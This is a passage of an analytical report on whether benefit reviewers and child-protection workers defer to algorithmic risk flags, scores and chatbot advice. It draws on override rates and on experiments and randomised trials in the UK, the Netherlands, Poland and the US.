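Hiding the flag from reviewers does not make the selection fair, because a group that the model selects too often will still face more delays. Government Transformation notes that the UK's public spending watchdog has reported growing concern about the fairness and transparency of such models.

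The Advances model covers only a small part of the UK's checks. In October 2025 it was the only machine-learning model DWP had deployed, and four others were in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A much larger programme, in which staff review existing Universal Credit claims, saved an estimated £581 million over three years. In 2024–25, reviewers found a mistake in 20% of the claims they examined, below the 24% DWP had expected.

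### Fewer than one override in a hundred

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Caseworkers asked each person a set of questions, entered the answers and received a profile. They could change it, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, as the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). The profiles determined support rather than eligibility for a benefit, but the caseworkers were in much the same position as benefit reviewers. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

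*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, treats how often reviewers reject recommendations as the practical test of whether human oversight is "nominal". A low override rate is a reasonable warning sign, but it can have several causes and does not by itself show that the caseworkers had stopped using their own judgment.

The simplest is that the reviewers would have reached the same result by themselves. Let *a* be the share of cases in which that is true, and let *d* be the share of the remaining cases in which the reviewer gives way to the tool. Then

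override rate = (1 − a) × (1 − d)

An override rate of 1% fits every row of this table.

| Would have agreed anyway (*a*) | Gives way after disagreeing (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 60% | 97.5% |

The reviewer never defers in the first row and nearly always defers in the last. An office can't tell from its override rate alone which row describes its reviewers.

The Dane County bail trial provides both terms. When the judge could not see the tool's recommendation, the decision differed from it in 284 of 943 cases (30%), so *a* was about 70%. When the judge could see it, the decision differed in 232 of 948 (24%). By this formula, the judge switched to the tool's recommendation in about 19% of the cases where they would have disagreed. This is a net figure, because seeing the recommendation may also have moved the judge away from it in some cases.

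In Poland, nobody recorded what the caseworkers would have decided without the profile. They probably gave way in many cases, because professionals often disagree about such judgments and would be unlikely to choose the same profile out of three 99% of the time. But even a high value of *d* would not prove automation bias, because a reviewer may be right to give way if the tool uses better information.

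Some caseworkers may also have lacked time or feared blame, and so accepted a profile they thought was wrong. Training these caseworkers to be more sceptical would not have helped, since they already doubted the profile.

Override statistics may miss some disagreement between caseworkers and the computer. A caseworker who expects an unhelpful profile can phrase a question differently, or record an ambiguous answer in the person's favour, so that the computer produces the profile the caseworker wanted. The official count would show no override, although the caseworker had effectively made the decision. Systems that rely on answers entered by their own reviewers are especially open to this.

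The rate at which staff reject a tool's results also depends on the task they are given. Amsterdam's staff may have rejected around half of their flags, about 50 times the Polish caseworkers' rate, but the difference does not directly measure how independent each group was. Smart Check recommended further investigation, which could produce new evidence that the application was sound. The Polish system gave its result at the end of an interview, and no investigation followed that might have contradicted it.

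Some systems make findings without human review. In Michigan, where the state falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, software made many of the findings this way. Their override rate was zero, but that is not evidence about how reviewers behave.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* describes a rule that evidence should raise confidence in a claim to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false. An override rate below 1% would be surprising if attentive reviewers were using a mediocre tool and were free to disagree with it. It would not be surprising if the tool were excellent, or if the reviewers had to defend every change to a manager.

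### Approval rates by risk tier

The main published figures for these systems don't include approval rates by risk tier. The Amsterdam figures cover flags and wrong flags, but not how many flagged and unflagged applicants eventually got the benefit. The UK figure counts rejections, and the Polish one counts changed profiles. It isn't clear that any benefit office has published approval rates for both its high-risk and low-risk cases.

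*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations exist of deployed systems in employment and welfare. Much of the existing work concerns the models or the law. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful on human-rights grounds. Researchers in Austria examined a model that sorted unemployed people into three tiers using their gender and care obligations, among other things, and researchers in Germany tested models that the employment service had never deployed. This work can help an office judge whether a model is lawful, accurate or fair, but it doesn't show what officials do with a flagged file.

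DWP is well placed to produce such figures. It could use its mixed queue to calculate approval rates when the flag is hidden, then measure the effect of a visible flag by showing reviewers the rating on a random share of requests. Amsterdam can no longer run either comparison on live cases because it has retired Smart Check, and caseworkers again make the first selection themselves.

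## Do caseworkers and officials follow wrong advice in experiments?

In experiments, researchers can choose who gets advice and deliberately make some of it wrong. In the experiments closest to benefit work, a chatbot's wrong suggestions led US caseworkers to miss many questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, but Dutch citizens and civil servants trusted an algorithm no more than they trusted human experts. These results are compatible because the US researchers measured how wrong advice affected accuracy, while the Dutch researchers compared trust in two sources of advice.

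### Wrong answers about food-benefit rules

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits, but government staff decide the claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the main US food-benefit programme. The researchers based the questions on mistakes found in audits of real cases, so most were hard. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only older or disabled clients can.

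The researchers randomly assigned 31 of the caseworkers to see only the questions and the other 94 to also see a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. A language model generated the suggestions, but the researchers chose them in advance and decided how many would be wrong. The number of wrong suggestions varied by caseworker from 0 to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 53%.

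| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The gains over working alone were 8, 24 and 27 percentage points. Even the low-quality chatbots helped on average, because they were right more often than the caseworkers alone.

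Wrong suggestions still made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those with no chatbot answered 38% correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds. That figure is imprecise because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it means that many caseworkers gave a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly alone.

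Some of this fall may reflect reasonable trust in the chatbot, even though a fall that large looks like automation bias. A caseworker who is 80% sure of an answer should switch to a different one suggested by the chatbot if the chatbot is right more than 80% of the time on questions of that kind. This assumes that the caseworker's doubts and the chatbot's mistakes are both spread evenly over the other options. Even the least accurate chatbots were right on at least 70% of the easy questions. A caseworker could therefore have trusted the chatbot about as much as its accuracy justified and still changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

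The evidence is clearer that the caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they had used about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Guo and colleagues distinguish this inability to judge the chatbot's quality from over-reliance.

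### Correct answers that caseworkers ignored

Caseworkers with a high-quality chatbot would have scored 98% by copying every suggestion, but they scored 76%, a difference of about ten questions out of 45. The shortfall began when the chatbot was about 80% accurate and was largest above 90%, where further improvements in the chatbot did little to improve caseworkers' scores. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers got 22% right without the chatbot and 65% right when every suggestion they saw was correct.

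The caseworkers did not know that the chatbot was perfect. On average, they thought about 76% of its suggestions were right, so it was reasonable to reject one when they felt sure of their own answer. This justification is weaker for the hard questions, where they scored 22%, about what a person would get by guessing. Following a chatbot they believed to be 76% accurate would have helped them a great deal there, but perhaps they didn't realise they were guessing.

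The researchers consider the correct advice that caseworkers didn't use a much larger problem than the wrong advice they followed. That conclusion is fair for an accurate chatbot, but it doesn't apply to high-risk flags. In Leila's office, 69% of flagged applications have no material error, so a reviewer who refused every flagged application would be wrong far more often than a caseworker who copied even the worst chatbot in the experiment.

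The experiment's advice also differs from a risk flag. A caseworker can check a suggested answer about a rule against their own knowledge or a manual. A flag gives only a probability, often with no hint of which fact in the file might be wrong. That could make a flag easier to dismiss, because it comes without an argument, or harder to refute, and the experiment can't show which. Government eligibility staff might also be harder to mislead about SNAP rules, because they know the rules better than these caseworkers, who cover a dozen or more programmes.

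Thirty-seven percent of participants failed a difficult check of whether they were reading carefully. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, partly because caseworkers are also distracted at work, and the results were similar without them. The typical time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so there was no sign that the chatbot made people rush. But the suggestions appeared gradually and took time to read, so caseworkers may have thought less about each question and still taken as long.

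### A low score for a good teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide about jobs instead of benefits. Each participant played a member of a Dutch school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

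The researchers made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the negative evaluation, so participants who followed the score had to dismiss someone whose evaluation was mixed or even the best of the three. If people defer to algorithms in particular, more participants should have followed the score when they believed an algorithm had produced it.

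| Participants | Number | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough that they could be due to chance. Citizens are relevant because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. When the researchers combined the two groups, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the experts. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points, so it's unlikely that people defer much more to algorithms than to experts, but the experiments can't rule out that they defer slightly more.

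The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the result to the scandal and not to a lasting distrust of algorithms. The evidence is only suggestive, because officials who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

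In all three experiments, most people ignored the score, regardless of its source. Between 77% and 89% of each group dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation, despite the claim that the score was 95% accurate. Some of those who appeared to follow the score may not have used it either. In the first experiment, 11.5% of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and nearly as many (11.2%) dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. If hardly anyone acts on a score, an experiment is unlikely to show that people act on it more when it comes from a machine.

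The task also had no right answer, because nobody can say which of the invented teachers deserved to lose their job. So we can't tell from the results whether the minority trusted the score too much or the majority trusted it too little.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. For about half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the rest, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

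| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that citizens did show selective adherence, whether the advice came from people or from an algorithm. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The overall difference has a p-value of 0.083 on an ordinary two-sided test and falls below the usual 0.05 only on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction in advance. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score. In the algorithm group, the difference was 1 point. The contrast between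 the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people are less selective with algorithms, but it offers little direct evidence that they are selective with algorithms.

Prejudice unrelated to the score could also explain the citizens' behaviour. Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan surname, so participants who were readier to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score would have produced the same figures as those who found her low score more believable. The researchers could have distinguished the two by sometimes giving a high-scoring teacher that surname. A benefit office would need to know the cause, because hiding the flag might prevent selective adherence but would not reduce prejudice that exists without it.

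Civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also acknowledge that officials may have wanted to look fair, since a panel with government links had invited them to take part. Officials may be less careful about a surname when they are working through many files a day than when they are answering a survey.

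Some evidence from real decisions points the other way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's research on Kentucky courts, where judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The comparison was observational, so the defendants may have differed in ways the data did not record.

### Two different tests of automation bias

The US caseworkers' results and the Dutch results can both be right. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who saw wrong advice with people who saw none, which measures how far advice changes an answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from human experts, which measures whether people give a machine extra deference. In symbols:

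effect of the advice = decisions with the tool's advice − decisions with no advice

extra deference to machines = decisions with the tool's advice − decisions with the same advice from a person

Suppose that reviewers would wrongly refuse 10% of sound applications like Leila's if nobody had raised a doubt about them, and 30% if the tool had flagged them. The two tests can then give very different results, depending on how the reviewers treat a colleague's warning. (The figures are invented.)

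| Reviewers | No warning | Warning from a colleague | Flag from the tool | Effect of the flag | Extra deference to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust any warning equally | 10% | 30% | 30% | +20 points | 0 points |
| Trust the tool more | 10% | 15% | 30% | +20 points | +15 points |
| Trust the tool less | 10% | 40% | 30% | +20 points | −10 points |

In every row, the flag causes 20 more wrong refusals per 100 sound applications. A researcher who ran only the Dutch kind of test on the reviewers in the top row would find no automation bias, even though the flag had tripled their wrong refusals. With only the US kind of test, a researcher would not learn whether it mattered that the flag came from a machine.

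Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had good reason to compare algorithmic advice with human advice. Earlier experiments had compared algorithmic advice only with no advice, so a numerical score from a human professional might have had the same effect. But their definition of automation bias doesn't mention a human adviser, so a reviewer who defers unduly to human and algorithmic advice alike still fits it. Their results are evidence against a special trust in machines, but they don't show how much a wrong flag harms applicants.

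The right comparison depends on what the tool replaces. If reviewers previously opened files without a warning, the office should compare the flag with no flag. In Amsterdam, Smart Check replaced a caseworker's warning, so the Dutch kind of comparison is more relevant there.

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 military cadets to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. This design shows both what each cadet thought without advice and whether cadets treated the algorithm's advice differently from a human's. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public from nine countries. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, though they can't prove it. Results from a target-identification task are weak evidence about benefit officials,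 but a researcher could use the same design with closed benefit files.

### Officials working on real claims

One newer experiment did involve officials who decide benefit claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, by Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), eight unemployment benefits adjudicators in Colorado reviewed real past claims, with an AI tool in some weeks and without it in others. The tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or the former employer, such as why the claimant had left a job, but it didn't score claims for risk.

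The adjudicators used 22% of the drafts unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest. The agency's quality reviewers, who didn't know how each version had been written, preferred the edited versions to the tool's own. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the edit rate has the same weakness as an override rate. Some of the 22% may have needed no changes, and the researchers didn't plant bad drafts to count how many the adjudicators would let through.

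The tool lengthened the questionnaires claimants would have received from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, though the quality reviewers saw no improvement on average and the adjudicators saved no meaningful time. Half a question is a small burden, but the tool led adjudicators to ask for more even as they edited its drafts and believed it was useful. A high-risk flag could similarly lead a careful reviewer to request another document.

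In the Fribourg experiment, a prediction tool also affected unemployment caseworkers' actions differently from their opinions. Arni and Körtner asked the caseworkers to forecast each person's time out of work, once before any prediction appeared and again about three months later. Seeing the tool's prediction changed the second forecast only modestly. This was sensible, because the tool's predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own forecasts. Yet the predictions changed whom the caseworkers called in for an early second meeting.

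A survey that asked those caseworkers only for their opinion would probably have found that the tool hardly mattered. The comparison is imperfect, because both forecasts exist for only 37% of the cases and the caseworkers had learned a lot about each person in the meantime. Still, it is a reason to doubt that questionnaire answers can substitute for observing what officials do with a case.

### What a survey task leaves out

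Neither the chatbot experiment nor the teacher experiments tested whether people stop looking for evidence. The Dutch participants saw the written evaluation in the same small table as the score, so they could hardly miss it, though they could disregard it. Gosciak and colleagues asked their caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers had only their own knowledge to check a wrong suggestion against. A reviewer in Leila's office, by contrast, has to open the landlord's letter to take it into account. Survey tasks like these would not detect a reviewer who judges fairly whatever they read but reads less of a file because of the flag.

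The experiments also left out normal workloads. A typical caseworker answered the 45 questions in around half an hour, with no clients waiting. The Colorado adjudicators had no backlog either, which may have changed how they worked. Quality reviewers preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the AI tool during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. To explain this, Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, benefited from more time and a clearer display, or taken more care because researchers were watching. Each of these would make officials in an experiment look more independent of a tool than their colleagues are on an ordinary day.

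Participants in the surveys were not accountable for their decisions. No supervisor asked why they had set aside a supposedly 95% accurate score, and no angry teacher confronted them for following it. In a benefit office, a reviewer might follow a flag for fear of approving a fraudulent claim, but might also doubt it after the applicant phones to explain a deposit. Because the surveys included neither pressure, they can't show which is stronger, and they could overstate or understate how often reviewers follow flags.

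Participants were also shown the advice every time, whereas office staff can stop consulting a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline. Reviewers can't avoid a flag that the software shows on every file, but they can learn to ignore it.

Child-protection workers in a live trial worked with real families, had full caseloads and risked blame. *Better Together?* reports that they changed which families they investigated but did not mechanically follow the tool.

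## What changes when child-protection workers are shown a risk score?

Child-protection agencies in the United States have let staff see a risk score on some live cases and not on others. No published study has tested a high-risk flag this way in a benefit office. Child protection is therefore one of the best settings for studying how officials respond to a score when their decision affects a real family.

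The decision differs from one about benefits, however. A teacher, nurse or relative reports a concern about a child to a hotline, and the agency calls this report a referral. A team of social workers then has a few minutes to decide whether to screen the family in, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. Screening in is more like sending Leila's file to the enforcement team than like refusing her benefit. Mistakes also have different consequences, because wrongly screening a family out may leave a child in danger.

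### The same number of investigations, but different children

The strongest evidence comes from Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?*, which reports a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people could look up a score for roughly half the households, chosen at random. After someone read the report aloud, one member (usually the supervisor) opened the tool, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed.

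The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. The chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The screen also showed these percentages, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

The tool relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult it but did not require them to. Teams recorded a score in 73% of the cases where one was available, and they may have looked at other scores without recording them.

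Without the tool, teams screened in about 30% of children, and the rate was almost the same for children with high scores as for those with low scores. Showing teams the score barely changed this pattern. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills reported that the tool slightly weakened the link between score and investigation. That result disappeared once they excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow teams that never used the tool.

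Children in the group with the tool went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17), even though the figures above, taken alone, would suggest that teams ignored the score. Since the total number of investigations did not change, Grimon and Mills conclude that teams had become better at choosing which children to investigate.

The improvement is clearest among children with the top score of 20. The researchers measured later harm with an index combining six kinds of hospital visit. When teams had no access to the tool, the top-scoring children they screened out averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on this index. Teams with the tool screened out about as many top-scoring children, but those children averaged only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean.

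Suppose that 100 children each have a risk score of 20, that 20 of them are in danger, and that the agency investigates 30 of them whether or not its workers see the score.

| | Investigated | In danger and investigated | In danger and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Score shown | 30 | 16 | 4 |

A study that recorded only investigation rates would find that the score had no effect.

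When the score was available, teams' notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody (by 4.1 percentage points) and to use words about timing, such as "new" and "prior" (by 4.3 points). The fall in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. If so, the tool had the opposite effect from a flag that makes a reviewer read less of the file. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted teams to consider the family's past.

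### How firm are the trial's results?

The 21% fall in injury admissions is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The result for screened-out children with a score of 20 is similarly uncertain (p = 0.070). The overall harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had registered only its six components in advance, not a way of combining them.

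Other results make it more likely that the effect is real. All six components fell, and combining them in several other ways gave similar results. For 11% of the children in the tool group, teams tried to see the score but the software could not display it. Those children fared about as well as children in the control group, as expected if the benefit came from seeing the score.

The evidence for particular groups is much weaker. Without the tool, teams screened in low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the two rates were similar. The tool may well have narrowed the gap, but the trial was too small to show by how much. It included only 170 Black children, and splitting them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. A screen-in rate based on 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more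 if some are siblings, because teams usually make one decision for the whole household.

Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding that a statistical software command had mishandled the comparison.

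### A score in the morning but not in the afternoon

The morning-only display that Haim and Vaithianathan studied began in December 2021, in a different county. It showed a similar score with a colour, from green to red, and one of five categories, from very low to very high, so it resembled a high-risk flag more than a bare number would.

The researchers conclude that the score modestly reduced screen-ins of low-risk children, did not affect screen-ins of higher-risk children, and had less influence over time. Their data contain about 130,000 observations, each of one child in one referral. The estimates of the effect of having the score available use only 22,792 of these, because many records lacked usable information about who had attended the meeting. The table gives the estimated change in the screen-in rate, in percentage points, when the score was available.

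| Risk category | Before adjustment | After full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −5.0 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −4.8 | −2.2 |
| High | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Very high | +1.1 | +1.6 |

Adjusting for the supervisor, the date and details of the referral shrinks the fall among very-low-risk children to 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 1. The adjusted figures also show a possible rise of about 5 points in the high category. The researchers found that the effect there differed from the effect on very-low-risk children, but they did not report whether the 5-point rise differed from zero, so the data don't rule out a response to high scores.

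The paper also reports that the score moved screened-in families toward a less intrusive kind of assessment, but this result depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the share of screened-in very-low-risk children assigned to the less intrusive assessment was about 80% without the score and 82% with it. After full adjustment, the share was lower with the score than without it.

A more basic problem is that the researchers could not carry out the before-and-after comparison of mornings and afternoons that they present as their method, because time stamps were unreliable, as they acknowledge among the study's limitations. After the tool arrived, teams screened in 48% of referrals in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, so a simple comparison would suggest that the score increased investigations. The estimated fall in investigations is only as reliable as the adjustments used to produce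 it. This study therefore deserves less weight than the randomised trial, despite its larger dataset.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the first months, but their tables give no estimates by month. Staff consulted the tool more often as time passed, so the effects did not fade because staff stopped looking at it. Staff may have learned to disregard the tool, or they may have learned from it and applied that knowledge in afternoon meetings too, which would also shrink the difference between sessions. The researchers think such learning is unlikely because staff took part in screening only a few times a month.

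The researchers also compared children just below and just above each boundary between the coloured categories, as the Wikipedia study did with flagged edits. Most comparisons showed no change. Crossing from high to very high, where the colour turned from orange to red, raised both screen-ins and formal investigations. Crossing from very low to low reduced screen-ins, which makes little sense as a response to a higher-risk label. With four boundaries and two outcomes, the researchers made eight comparisons, so the effect of the red label could be due to chance and needs to be tested in another study.

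### What teams said about the score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals that took an average of 12 minutes each. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional view. Teams with access to the risk score looked at it only after that, so the transcripts show what they thought before and after seeing it.

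The teams paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another dismissed mid-range scores as useless. Teams had to decide whether to investigate, and a mid-range score gave them no reason to choose either way.

Teams took an extreme score as confirmation and moved on if it matched their view, but otherwise looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They pointed out that the score did not account for the new allegation, that old problems had already led to an investigation, or that a social worker was already in contact with the family. These were often good reasons, but the researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with. A score that supported a team's mistaken first view could therefore have made the mistake harder to notice.

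Some of the teams' explanations were wrong. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them. The caseworkers could not tell which facts the score already took into account, and a benefit reviewer who doesn't know what went into a flag has the same problem.

High scores changed two decisions. In one case, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's unexplained cuts, and the team changed its decision. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because another referral about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation covering both. Neither change was automation bias, because the score prompted the team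 to look more closely at evidence it already had.

Two changes in 207 referrals is less than 1%, but this understates the score's influence because only some teams could see it. A fairer rate would count only cases where the score conflicted with the team's first view, but Eiermann and colleagues do not give that number. They also found no significant association between scores and final decisions. But their estimate is so imprecise that the odds of screening in a child with a score of 20 could be three times as high as for a child with a score of 1, or much lower. The caseworkers also knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to justify their decisions.

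### The results by risk tier

The transcripts came from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. They randomised by team and day, so a family without a score the first time could get one when it was reported again. Grimon and Mills, whose own trial kept each household in the same group, report that the Douglas County trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial lacked the power to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. In results that Eiermann and colleagues describe as suggestive, teams with the score screened out low-risk cases at least as often as teams without it and screened in high-risk cases slightly more often.

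A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a clearer response to high scores. It randomised access to a score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment.

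| Study | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | Investigation rate about the same | Rate about the same, but teams chose different children |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | About 4 points fewer screen-ins | No clear change; a rise of about 5 points in one category is possible |
| Douglas County transcripts | Teams accepted scores that matched their view | Two decisions changed |
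| Douglas County trial | No fall in screen-outs | Slightly more screen-ins |
| Baron and colleagues | Little change | More placements and services |

All the studies found that staff did not follow the score mechanically, but they differ on where it had an effect. If Haim and Vaithianathan are right, the score mainly reassured teams about low-risk families, whereas in Northampton it mainly increased action for high-risk children. Neither effect is necessarily a bias. Fewer investigations of low-risk families could mean fewer needless visits or more missed abuse. More foster care could protect children or separate families unnecessarily, although the fall in later reports in Northampton is more consistent with protection.

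### Why did high scores change so little?

The score may have added little to what teams already knew. Workers could look up nearly all the information the tool used, and in Douglas County they had reviewed the family's history before they saw the score. But the score must have added something, because it reduced injuries in the trial by Grimon and Mills.

A narrower version of this explanation fits better. Even without the tool, teams in that trial knew the families' histories, and they did not investigate families with long histories much more often than others. They evidently thought that history alone was a weak reason for a new investigation, so a score summarising it gave them little reason to investigate more, however well it predicted removal. They had some grounds for this view, since the agency had already investigated 30% of the top-scoring children in the previous year, and state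 law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules one out for others, whatever the family's history.

Team discussion may also have kept workers from deferring too much to the score. A caseworker who wants to follow the score has to persuade colleagues, who may have noticed something that contradicts it. Haim and Vaithianathan therefore think that automation bias is less of a concern in group meetings. The stronger response among Northampton's supervisors would fit this explanation if they decided alone, but they were also making a different decision. No study has compared teams with individuals on the same child-protection cases. Grimon and Mills could not distinguish the tool's effect on harm in larger teams from its effect in smaller ones, and the agency had not assigned team size at random.

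The pattern barely changed, and workers' failure to look at the score does not explain why. If 73% of teams looked, and looking raised the screen-in rate for high-scoring children by 10 percentage points, the trial would have shown a rise of about 7 points among all high-scoring children whose teams had access. Teams also looked at high scores about as often as low ones.

However, workers were also free to disregard the score, which may have mattered more than their freedom not to open it. They could have responded more strongly under a rule like Allegheny County's, which made it harder to depart from the score. But discretion alone doesn't explain a weak response, because Northampton's supervisors also kept theirs and still acted on high scores.

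The best-supported explanation is therefore that the score described the family's past, while the decision depended mainly on the new allegation. Of the possible explanations, this one applies least to benefit offices.

### What carries over to benefit offices?

A benefit tool, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check, usually scores many of the facts that the reviewer has to judge. The child-protection workers knew that their tool's score did not take the new allegation into account, so they had an obvious reason to rely on their own judgment. Benefit reviewers don't have that reason, and can easily treat a flag as a decision on the application or count the same bank statement twice, once through the score and once in their own review.

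When child-protection workers follow a high score and screen a family in, they also take up an investigator's time, and the agency can't visit everyone. Sending Leila's file to the enforcement team takes up staff time too, which may restrain reviewers in much the same way. But refusing her benefit takes little staff time and may even save the office money. A reviewer who can refuse every flagged application without running out of staff time or money might follow flags far more often than these teams followed scores.

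Fear of blame may also affect the two groups differently. A child-protection worker who dismisses a high score may later learn that the child was badly hurt, which is a strong reason to follow the score. The teams showed restraint despite this pressure, but that is only weak evidence that benefit reviewers, who face less severe consequences, would be at least as independent. The teams could share responsibility and had been told plainly that the score was only one piece of information, while a benefit reviewer working alone may have neither protection.

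The teams also saw a score on a 20-point scale, sometimes with a category, and had no instruction to investigate above a particular number. In Douglas County, teams dismissed a 12 as uninformative, but a benefit reviewer who sees only a flag can't discount a weak warning that way.

The lesson about measurement applies more readily to benefit offices, because it doesn't depend on what the tool predicts. Investigation rates didn't change, and Grimon and Mills could tell that decisions had improved only because they had hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams had produced. A benefit office would need a similarly independent check, such as audits by people who don't know which applications the tool flagged.

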